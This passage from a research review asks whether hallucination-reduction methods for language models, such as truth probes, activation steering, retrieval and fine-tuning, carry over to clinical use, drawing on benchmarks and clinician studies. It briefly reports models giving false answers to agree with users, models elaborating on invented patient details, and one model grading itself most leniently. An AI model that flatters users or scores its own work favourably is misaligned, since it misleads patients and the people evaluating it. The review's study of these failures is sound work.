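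Greedy decoding may also be a weak baseline for a model that writes such long answers. Contrastive search, which penalises repetitive text and does not compare drafts, achieved 4.2 points of the 5.8-point gain on MedQA. Ordinary sampling beat greedy decoding on seven of the eight medical scores. Part of APCD's gain may therefore come from avoiding problems such as repetition.

APCD's success in both fields is little evidence for a general truth signal, because the method does not use one. It generates several drafts and keeps the most probable one. Letting GPT-4o mini choose among the drafts instead raised accuracy on NEJM from 76.6% to 80.1%, so APCD had discarded some correct answers.

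The study cannot show how far ITI and DoLa carry over to medicine. The general tests used Llama models and the medical tests used a Qwen-based one, so no model was tested on both. Zheng and colleagues did not try ITI on medical questions because it was hard to transfer to Qwen. The medical tests also measured only exam accuracy.

The earlier test by Dong and colleagues comes closer to answering this question because the same models answered both general and medical questions. Their correction helped the Llama model about equally on TruthfulQA and the medical test MedHallu but hardly at all on MedQA and PubMedQA, so the format of the question seems to have mattered at least as much as the subject. Although MedHallu was scored leniently, the gain on it is the best sign so far that an improvement on TruthfulQA can come with an improvement in medicine.

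### A truth signal that weakens between two medical exams

Steering needs a signal that keeps its meaning when the questions change. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested this within medicine. They took 500 MedQA questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, abbreviated clinical notes and internet slang. Four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters then judged whether each answer was correct. Linear probes trained on the models' activations for the textbook versions reached an average AUROC of 0.775 on new textbook questions. The table shows how much this fell when one aspect of the questions changed:

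| Change | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Different medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Different writing styles | 0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, the probes scored between 0.52 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. The difference between the effects of style and exam is less certain than it appears in the table. For each writing style, the researchers reported results from the layer that worked best on the test questions, but for the other exams they kept the layer chosen on MedQA. With other ways of choosing the layer, the average drop across writing styles ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, which was always smaller than the drop on MedMCQA but sometimes larger than the drop on MMLU.

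The relatively small effect of writing style is useful for clinics, where doctors and patients phrase questions very differently. The probes also worked on 84 questions that people had posted online, with AUROCs of 0.695 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 for Llama-3-8B. They were much weaker for the two smaller models, at 0.606 and 0.542.

The failure on MedMCQA is harder to explain. When the researchers rewrote 100 of its questions as MedQA-style patient cases, the AUROC hardly changed (0.559, against 0.561 for the originals), so the question format was not responsible. Probes trained on MedMCQA also did poorly on MedQA, scoring only 0.607. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong options. The models may also have encoded fewer of the MedMCQA answers, and a probe cannot detect information that a model lacks. The poor MedQA result does not rule this out,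 because training on questions whose answers a model lacks would also produce a poor probe.

Even where the signal carried over, the probes tended to reject correct statements containing a negation. Many medical warnings take this form, such as "do not take methotrexate during pregnancy". Average AUROC also varied across the 15 specialties, from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in kidney medicine.

The probes' confidence scores were also badly calibrated. On average, they differed from the actual share of correct answers by 34 percentage points, and by about 14 after a standard rescaling. In one model, the best cutoff for separating right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. A system that decides when to abstain using a cutoff set on textbook questions could therefore accept or reject almost everything written as a clinical note. For the two larger models,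 asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading the probability of "Yes" worked about as well as the probe.

### What this implies for signals learned outside medicine

Applying a direction learned on TruthfulQA to clinical questions is a bigger change than applying one learned on a medical exam, because both the subject and the source of the false answers differ. TruthfulQA's false answers are things people believe, exam writers invent theirs to catch students, and a deployed model's errors may resemble neither. A signal failed to carry over between MedQA and MedMCQA, which shows that sharing a subject is not enough. This makes transfer from TruthfulQA to the clinic less likely, but it is not a direct test, because Mishra and colleagues did not train a probe on TruthfulQA or steer a model.

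Evidence from outside medicine also shows that signals of wrong answers can fail to transfer between subjects. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) looked for small groups of neurons whose activity predicts a wrong answer. In five models, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on other subjects. However, the subjects also differed in task. The finance questions asked for the sentiment of a sentence, and the coding questions asked whether a program had a security flaw. Wrong answers to these questions are hardly hallucinations, so the comparison may exaggerate how much a change of subject matters for factual questions.

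A model can have a general truthfulness signal even if a probe trained on one subject fails on another, because the probe may have picked up a narrower signal. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any of these five types worked well on the others. All five probes failed when the model gave a false answer to agree with a user, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the types of truth and lying together worked on every one, so the model did have a general signal.

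That signal was not much use for steering, though. Pushing the model along the general direction made its answers slightly worse, while pushing it along directions specific to one type of truth made it more confident in correct answers. If this holds in medicine, a signal that detects errors across subjects could still be the wrong one to steer with, and a hospital would do better to learn directions from clinical examples. The hospital would probably also need separate examples of users insisting on false claims, which Tripathi and colleagues used to train their gated steering.

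Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual questions and in later layers for reasoning questions, and that prompt instructions also affect these directions. Clinical cases usually require both recall and reasoning, so a layer chosen for short factual questions may not suit them.

Larger models could have more consistent truth signals than the models tested on the medical exams. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, though it used only short questions to test how well those directions transferred. Ying and colleagues found good transfer between types of truth, which fits this pattern, but they tested statements much simpler than medical cases.

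### Health results on general benchmarks

TruthfulQA includes health questions, which could show whether gains on the benchmark extend to medicine. *Inference-Time Intervention* broke down its results by category and found improvements in most categories, with no clear pattern in which improved most. This is mildly encouraging, but the health questions are about popular misconceptions and do not resemble a doctor's questions about a patient.

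Scores on TruthfulQA's health and medicine questions also depend on the prompt. *BioMistral* (2024), which introduced the medical model of that name, compared several models on these questions and found that they did considerably better when the prompt stated that it was testing their truthfulness. A higher score may therefore reflect more caution rather than more medical knowledge.

Newer benchmarks allow comparisons between health and other subjects. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 short factual questions in six fields, including health, without access to search. Models gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one and scored zero for declining. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall score, 4.8 out of 100, but Grok 4 led in health, so the overall ranking did not identify the best model for health questions. Overall scores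 have since risen, with Claude Fable 5.2 listed at 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with 17 model configurations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. In the first three fields, an automated judge looked up the sources that the model cited and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it.

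Models that hallucinated less in other fields usually hallucinated less in medicine too. Across the 15 configurations without web search, the rank correlation between published rates for medicine and research questions was 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order of models in both. The correlation with medicine was 0.88 for legal cases and 0.72 for coding. This supports using general results to shortlist models. *Safetywashing* (2024) raises the possibility that truthfulness benchmarks mostly track general capability, which would explain why stronger models tend to do better in every field.

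A correlation between models does not show that a remedy will work equally well in each field, however. Fan and colleagues tested some models with and without reasoning or web search, and the effects varied widely:

| Change | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning added | 46.4% → 33.5% | 79.4% → 75.3% | 72.7% → 74.0% | 36.8% → 32.2% |
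| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search added | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search added | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% |

Reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's hallucination rate by almost 13 points on legal cases, but this gain did not carry over to medical guidelines. In an older model, GPT-5, reasoning did lower the medical rate, from 92.8% to 83.8%, so its effect also depends on the model. Search cut Claude's hallucination rate by about two-thirds on medical questions but raised it slightly on coding questions.

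The absolute rates are high partly because the test counts a correct statement as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with people only on research questions, where the two agreed 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The judge could be less accurate on medical guidelines. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published guidelines, so they resemble written exam questions more than questions asked in a consultation.

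Some benchmarks include medical documents but avoid difficult medicine. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes FACTS Grounding, a test in which models answer requests using a long document. Some of the documents are medical, but the people who wrote the requests were told to avoid anything that required expert knowledge. *MedRiskEval* (2025) used 219 of the medical items to test a family of small medical models. For one version trained on a broad range of clinical instructions, the share of sentences supported by the document rose by more than 10%, but these results measure faithfulness to a document rather than factuality.

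### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would test the same models and methods on both general and clinical questions. For each model, researchers would set ITI's directions and strength once using TruthfulQA and once using clinical questions, and choose DoLa's layers the same way. With those settings fixed, each version would write free-text answers to new general and clinical questions. At least one model should have far more than 8 billion parameters, because there is little evidence on whether truth signals become more consistent with size.

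If gains in truthfulness carry over from general to clinical questions, the version tuned on TruthfulQA should improve on clinical questions by most of the amount that the medically tuned version does. If the gains are specific to the benchmark, only the medically tuned version should give better clinical answers.

A test of whether gains from inference-time intervention (ITI) carry over to clinical questions would need the unmodified model, random activation shifts of the same size and a good prompt as controls. The prompt matters because a few worked examples beat ITI in one of its original comparisons. With LLaMA-7B, 49.5% of TruthfulQA answers were true and informative with the examples, 43.5% with ITI and 51.4% with both.

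Clinicians who do not know which version produced an answer should count its false claims and omissions separately and mark those that could change treatment. Researchers should also record how often each version declines to answer.

The number of answers needed is large but manageable. In the orthodontic study by Allaf and Ozcan, 13% of answers contained something that could alter treatment. Detecting a fall from 13% to 8% with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level would take about 600 answers per version if each version answered different questions, and probably fewer if all versions answered the same ones.

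## Whether clinicians' judgements confirm the automatic scores

Most of the gains in the preceding sections come from exam scores or automated judges, largely because clinicians' time is expensive. In a study from the US National Library of Medicine, annotators needed about two minutes for each judgement, so one person would have taken roughly 190 hours to check the study's 5,543 items once. An imperfect automated judge can still rank systems correctly if its mistakes affect all of them equally, but a method that changes the length or style of answers can change those mistakes too. Such a method could raise automatic scores without giving clinicians better answers.

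Exam scores have been a poor substitute for clinical evaluation. *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026), the National Library of Medicine study, cites a review of 39 medical benchmarks in which high exam scores did not carry over to tests of clinical practice and safety.

Automated judges have agreed better with people, but often under favourable conditions. The judge in the gated steering study matched all three human reviewers on only 18 pairs of answers. The specialists in the German guideline benchmark could tell which answers used retrieval.

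### A judge and a clinician score the same answers

Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, provide a more direct comparison. The researchers, all at the Mayo Clinic, tested four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that patients might ask after surgery. They compared the base model, a version fine-tuned (trained further) on 450 example questions and answers, a version that retrieved passages from about 360 pages of patient education material, and a version that combined fine-tuning with retrieval.

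Each version answered 150 test questions. The 100 routine ones were new, but the researchers had already used the other 50, which covered emergencies and unrelated topics, to choose settings for the modified versions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the answers with reference answers and scored them for hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). A clinician who did not know which version had written an answer scored them on the same scale. Three clinicians also judged whether each answer was correct. The correlations in the table compare how the judge and the clinician ranked the answers:

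| | Base model | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, automated judge | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Hallucination score, clinician | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Judge–clinician correlation, hallucination | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Judge–clinician correlation, faithfulness | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Correct answers to 120 postoperative questions | 85.0% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 96.7% |

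The clinician's scores confirmed the judge's main result, that all three modified versions hallucinated significantly less than the base model and did not differ significantly from each other. Fine-tuning had a slightly better average than retrieval in the judge's scores but a slightly worse one in the clinician's, so neither set of averages is a sound basis for choosing between the two methods.

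The three clinicians' judgements of correctness were less favourable to the methods than the hallucination scores were. On the 120 questions about postoperative care, only the version with both fine-tuning and retrieval was significantly more accurate than the base model. The test could have missed smaller gains, but a hospital that looked only at hallucination scores would probably have expected a clearer benefit from either method alone.

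Part of the fall in hallucination scores may also come from the test design. The other 30 questions were unrelated to surgery, and the correct response was to decline them. The modified versions had instructions to do so and declined at least 27. The base model had no such instructions and answered all 30. If the reference answers were refusals, the judge and the clinician may have treated even true answers as unsupported. In the extreme case where all 30 answers scored 5, the base model's average on the remaining 120 questions would have been about 1.6, much closer to the modified versions' scores.

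Length may have contributed too. The base model's answers averaged 562 words, while those of the modified versions averaged between 105 and 145, which left less room for unsupported claims. The three clinicians still rated the shorter answers as more complete (4.5 to 4.6 out of 5, against 3.9 for the base model), which suggests that the answers with lower hallucination scores did not omit more. However, the difference in length could have helped the clinicians guess which answers came from the base model.

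### Why agreement matters more as errors become rarer

The automated judge and the clinician agreed most closely on the base model's answers. Prabha and colleagues suggest that automated evaluation may be less reliable for more complex or nuanced answers. That would make remedies harder to compare, because small mistakes by the judge matter more when few hallucinations remain.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of the answers that contain a hallucination and 5% of those that do not. If a base model hallucinates in 40% of its answers, the judge will flag 39% of them, which is close to the true rate. If a method lowers the true rate to 5%, the judge will flag about 9% of answers, and just over half of those will contain no hallucination. If a second method halves the true rate to 2.5%, the judge will still flag about 7%.

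The ranking can even reverse if the second remedy changes how answers are written. If the new style raises the judge's false alarms from 5% to 8%, the reported rate will be about 10%, and the better system will look worse than the one with twice as many hallucinations. An automated judge can therefore be accurate enough to show that a remedy beats an unmodified model but too inaccurate to choose between two remedies that both work.

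The weaker correlations do not prove that the judge made more mistakes on the modified versions. At least half of those versions' answers received the best hallucination score, and a rank correlation tends to fall when most scores are the same, because small disagreements then have a large effect on the order. The 30 unrelated questions may also have raised the base model's correlation, because the judge and the clinician could easily agree on them. But similar scores are probably not the whole explanation, because the version with both additions had the least varied scores and still had a higher hallucination correlation than the fine-tuned version.

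A second clinician's hallucination scores would have shown how much agreement to expect between two people. For correctness, agreement among the three clinicians was moderate to fairly good, with a kappa of 0.62 for the base model, 0.41 for fine-tuning, 0.68 for retrieval and 0.45 for the two combined. Kappa tends to fall when nearly all answers are correct. Some of the apparent decline in the judge's performance could therefore reflect how hard the remaining cases are for anyone to judge.

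The judge also belonged to the same Gemini family as the models it graded, and the researchers acknowledge that a judge may give higher scores to text from its own family. This bias would not necessarily distort a comparison between four versions of one model, but it would be a serious concern when comparing Gemini with its competitors.

### Relevant questions with wrong answers

Colelough and colleagues gave Llama-70B-Instruct, an open model, passages from medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer from each one. Medically trained annotators compared the questions and answers with the passages and found hallucinations in 1,090 of the 5,543 items (19.7%), even though the model had the source text in its prompt.

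That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would mislead a doctor who asks it a question, partly because the definition of hallucination included irrelevant content and failure to follow instructions as well as false claims. The format also mattered, as annotators raised an objection to or left critical feedback on 43% of the list questions and 32% of the multiple-choice questions, but only 10% to 13% of the items in each of the other formats. For list and multiple-choice questions, the model had to supply convincing wrong options as well as the right answer, which it would not have to do when answering a doctor.

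In the same experiment, 98.8% of the items received the highest rating for what the researchers call plausibility. They conclude that non-experts would find almost all of the content plausible, although nearly one in five items contained a hallucination. However, the annotators had rated how relevant each item was to general practice, so a question about a common drug could get the highest rating even if its answer gave the wrong dose.

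The result still shows that a relevance score can miss almost all hallucinations. Only 67 items received less than the top relevance rating, so at least 1,023 of the 1,090 hallucinated items received it. In the postoperative study, the clinicians also gave all four systems similar relevance ratings despite large differences in hallucination.

### What eight models can show

In a second experiment, clinicians ranked eight models' answers to the textbook questions and labelled each answer good, okay or bad. Models with lower hallucination rates tended to have higher usefulness scores (rank correlation −0.71, p = 0.058).

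With only eight models, this correlation is very uncertain. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to −0.94, so the true relationship could be anywhere from almost absent to nearly perfect. Swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking could have lowered the p-value to 0.046, below the usual threshold of 0.05, or raised it to about 0.07. The result is consistent with clinicians preferring models that hallucinate less, but it can't establish that they do.

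Even a firm correlation between hallucination and usefulness ratings would not show that reducing a model's hallucinations makes its answers more useful. A stronger model may hallucinate less and also explain things better, and clinicians may mainly value the explanation. The clinicians seem to have supplied both the hallucination labels and the usefulness ratings. If so, the correlation mostly shows that clinicians give lower marks to answers in which they noticed an error, not that an automated judge's scores predict what clinicians prefer.

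Agreement between clinicians depended strongly on the task, although Colelough and colleagues describe it as high. Two annotators agreed closely on whether a textbook item was valid, with an average kappa of 0.92. For the labels good, okay and bad, kappa was 0.57 to 0.61. Agreement on the order of the eight answers to a question was close to chance, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 to 0.18, where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones. Ignoring ties, this means that two clinicians put a given pair of answers in the same order only 53% to 59% of the time.

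Annotators' preferences became much more consistent when averaged over many questions. The five most active annotators each made more than 400 judgements, and their overall model rankings closely matched the combined ranking (tau above 0.82), although that ranking included their own judgements. An automated judge that disagrees with one clinician about the best answer may therefore be no worse than a second clinician. A fair test would compare the judge's verdicts with those of several clinicians on clear-cut matters, such as whether a dose is right, and would compare preferences only after averaging them over many questions.

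### Why published reductions cannot be ranked

A hospital choosing a remedy might prefer to skip individual studies and consult a summary. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, the systematic review mentioned in the section on retrieval, provides a table of the reduction in hallucinations for each strategy. It seems to put human review far ahead of everything else, but the review's own text describes several of the figures differently:

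| Strategy | "Reduction" in the table | What the text describes |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 85–95% | Overall accuracy |
| Retrieval | 30–50% | Fewer factual errors than a base model without retrieval |
| Knowledge graphs (structured medical facts) | 25–45% | Lower hallucination rates on specialised questions |
| Chain-of-Medical-Thought | 38% | Fewer "catastrophic" hallucinations in medical reports |
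| Self-reflection | 20–35% | Better factual accuracy |
| Red teaming (deliberately provoking errors) | 20–40% | Better detection of hallucinations |
| Specialised training | 15–25% | Fewer hallucinations than with standard training |

The 85–95% figure for human review is an accuracy level, not a reduction in errors. A final accuracy of 90% would mean that clinicians removed half of the errors if the model started at 80%, but none if it started at 90%. The main text does not name a study as the source of the 85–95% or report the models' accuracy before review, so readers cannot convert the figure into a reduction.

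The text reports self-reflection's effect as an improvement in accuracy, which is also a different measure from a reduction in errors. A 25% relative improvement would remove 37.5% of the errors if accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, but 79% if it rose from 76% to 95%. Red teaming only finds weaknesses, which developers then have to fix by some other method.

The 38% is the only figure in the table attributed to a single study in the main text. It comes from Jiang and colleagues, who developed Chain-of-Medical-Thought, a method that makes a model follow the steps of a clinical diagnosis when it writes a medical report. Their result covers only the MediHall Score's most serious category of error, which includes missed diseases as well as invented ones. A method that prevented omissions could therefore score well without reducing false claims. Other studies in the table instead report percentages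 for factual errors in answers to questions.

The figure for specialised training comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to distinguish factual from hallucinated text. Its baseline was a model with standard training, while the baseline for retrieval was a model without retrieval, so the lower percentage for training could reflect a stronger baseline. Prabha and colleagues tested fine-tuning and retrieval on the same model and questions and found no significant difference.

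Results can also fall well outside the ranges. Retrieval reduced the number of answers with a hallucination by about 90% in the German benchmark, but GPT-4o produced slightly more answers with false statements when Kim, Sohn and colleagues gave it passages from a very large medical collection. The 30–50% range describes a group of earlier studies and does not predict how a new system will perform.

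The quality of the evidence is also a problem. The reviewers searched for studies published up to April 2025, so their results predate the strongest current models. They rated 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. Seven of the 44 were themselves systematic reviews, so the same experiment may have been counted more than once. Most studies described effectiveness in words rather than with standardised measures. The reviewers did not combine the results in a meta-analysis because the studies differed too much, which also makes it unsafe to rank the rows of their table.

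### Human review when the model is wrong

Clinicians can reduce harm only if they notice the model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026), the randomised trial cited earlier by Wang and colleagues, tested how physicians respond when a model gives them false advice. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources.

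The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations without errors and gave the other half recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the cases with a planted error. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the connection between nerves and muscles. The model's recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

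Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only three of the six cases contained planted errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger. If the flawed advice had no effect on the other three, the 14-point difference would mean an average of about 28 points on the cases with errors.

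About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Letting clinicians ignore the advice therefore did not protect them from its errors.

Bihorac points out that everyone in the trial had taken the training course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped, although Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that it made no difference. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Because the researchers planted errors in half the cases, the results show how physicians respond to a wrong answer, not how much harm a model with rare errors would do overall.

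Even so, Qazi and colleagues provide better evidence about human review than the 85–95% figure, because they randomised physicians and measured their decisions. In a study that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians in simulated encounters noticed only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians noticed none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. Experienced specialists would probably catch more, especially with a guideline open and time to check each claim, but in a busy clinic they may have neither.

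One trial in ordinary care had more reassuring results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But similar notes could also mean that the chatbot's suggestions usually matched what the physicians would have written anyway. The comparison did not isolate cases in which the chatbot was wrong, so it is weaker evidence about errors than the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

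One proposed safeguard is to have physicians record their own assessment before they see the model's, but little evidence so far supports it. Bihorac describes a trial with 70 US physicians in which reasoning scores averaged 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that was not significant. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with help from an AI that became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

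## Which failures remain when patients use the answers

A patient who reads a chatbot's answer at home may act on it with no clinician to notice what is wrong or missing. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, warns that chatbots' advice is often misleading or dangerous, though it accepts that overstretched health systems make chatbots look like an accessible alternative. Some people consider unsupervised use acceptable if the model rarely makes things up, because many patients would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment or get no advice.

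Others object that an answer with no false sentences can still lead to harm if it leaves out the symptom that should send the patient to hospital, builds on a mistake in the question, or confuses the reader. Each side has some evidence. On a benchmark of difficult medical cases, every language model had less potential for severe harm than doing nothing. But in a randomised study, people who used a chatbot judged medical scenarios no better than people who used a search engine or their other usual methods.

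### Advice that the answer leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) introduced the NOHARM benchmark. It contains 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, plus 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or arranging follow-up, on a scale from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. For a patient with a simple urinary infection, leaving out a suitable antibiotic would be an error of omission, and recommending opioids for the pain would be an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action put it in the most serious category.

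The main analysis compared 20 language models with four clinical tools that search medical sources. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. LiSA, an assistant for clinicians, had the lowest rate, according to its developer, AMBOSS, in *Independent benchmark* (2026). But the four clinical tools did not differ significantly from one another, so LiSA's first place means little. As a group, the clinical tools outscored the four best general models, whereas Vishwanath and colleagues found the opposite with medical exams.

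These percentages describe what could happen if someone treated the answer as a complete plan, not how often people were injured. The questions came from doctors, who know which details a specialist needs. All the models did worse on the variants of these questions, even though the right advice was the same, and patients' own descriptions vary much more than the variants do.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which would remain even if a system removed every inappropriate recommendation. Removing only false statements would probably eliminate fewer severe errors than that, because a recommendation can be inappropriate without containing anything false.

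The benchmark's main score leads to the same conclusion. It combines precision P, the share of an answer's recommendations that are appropriate, with recall R, the share of the appropriate actions that the answer includes, and gives severe errors more weight in both:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A hypothetical answer with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.60 scores 0.74. Perfect precision would raise the score only to 0.75, while a recall of 0.70 would raise it to 0.81. Nearly all the models that Wu and colleagues tested had lower recall than precision, so adding missing advice could raise their scores more than removing bad advice.

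However, the automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor might arrange a follow-up visit without a reminder, so the benchmark may overstate the danger to patients when doctors use the answers. A patient at home is less likely to know that a follow-up visit is necessary.

*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in six models, which were scored separately for harm from omission and harm from commission. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model averaged above 0.61 for commission. GPT-5.2 scored much lower than Mistral Large for commission (0.09 against 0.61) but higher for omission (1.13 against 0.86). However, the scores came from Anthropic's Opus, one of the six models tested, and Opus gave itself the lowest omission score. In the preregistered analysis,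 the result for GPT-5.2 was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Few of the methods in the earlier sections target omissions. Checking a draft claim by claim can only remove or correct what the draft contains. Retrieval helps if the search finds the missing warning, but Kim, Sohn and colleagues found that models became less likely to mention a fact when the search missed it. In NOHARM, a prompt asking for complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because the developers had already tuned the tools' instructions. Review by a model from another company, which can add what the first model left out, also helped. Scores were about 2.6 points higher than when a model reviewed its own work.

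### False details in the patient's question

Patients misremember the names of tests and repeat false things they have read online. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) tested how six models respond to such errors. They wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented detail, and had physicians check them. According to HealthDay, the invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". A response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what a high neurostatin level means.

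The models did this in 50% to 82% of responses, depending on the model and the prompt. A warning in the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, improved from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 brought no significant improvement. That is unsurprising, because once a test name is in the prompt, the most likely next words are often about it.

The study probably overstates the benefit of the warning prompt, because every case contained an invented detail and a model that treated everything as doubtful would have scored perfectly. A fair test would mix real and invented terms, since a patient with a real but rare test result needs a model that treats the result as real. The rates also apply only to questions that contain a false detail, and nobody knows how many patients' questions do. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones may do much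 better, as the strongest models did under pressure from users in the study by Tripathi and colleagues.

A warning in the prompt is still the obvious first step because it takes almost no effort to add. Searching a reliable medical reference may be the better second step. If the reference has no entry for "serum neurostatin", the system can tell the patient so and ask them to check the name on the report. Gated steering reduced the acceptance of false claims about a patient's record, but patients at home often don't give the model a record to check the claim against. Abstaining when sampled answers disagree won't help if every sampled answer treats the invented test as real.

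### Conversations that have already gone wrong

In a long conversation, the false detail can also come from the model. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, tested whether models recover from earlier errors. They had a language model rewrite realistic health conversations from HealthBench so that both the user's and the assistant's messages led towards a mistake.

In one of the original conversations, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating, and the assistant tells the user to call emergency services. In the rewritten version, the assistant blames the symptoms on stress or tiredness and suggests resting at home. The user agrees and asks how best to rest. A good reply has to urge emergency care for a possible heart attack instead of answering that question.

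A second part of the benchmark asks about published case reports. One question concerns a man with blood in his urine and asks for his tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist. Sixty physicians in China reviewed the 4,695 test items and the criteria for grading them. The hallucination rate is the share of those criteria that a model's answers failed:

| Model | Conversations | Case reports |
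|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% |

Llama 4 Scout had the highest rate on the conversations, at 79.3%. On both parts combined, rates ranged from 29.1% for Claude to 59.0% for Qwen. Claude's rate on conversations was less than half that of any other model, but its rate on case reports was not the lowest, so a low rate on case reports does not reliably predict how a model will handle a misled patient.

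Each item has about four criteria, some of which require the answer to include particular advice, so the rates mix omissions with false statements. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the rates also count a harmless slip and a missed heart attack equally. DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own. The benchmark does not compare the same question in a short and a long conversation, so it provides little evidence about the effect of conversation length. It does show that models often continue from a mistake that is already in the conversation.

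This suggests a remedy that Lu and colleagues did not test. Before answering, the system could extract the patient's symptoms from the conversation and give them to a second model without the earlier advice. The second model would receive the chest pain and sweating but not the suggestion to rest. Self-critique within the same conversation is less promising because the model would reread the misleading messages. Methods that make a model more faithful to its context could make the answers worse, because the context here is wrong.

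### What gets lost between the patient and the model

A model can answer medical questions correctly and still fail to help patients. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. They then chose a course of action on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

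The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, which could use any method they would normally use at home. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

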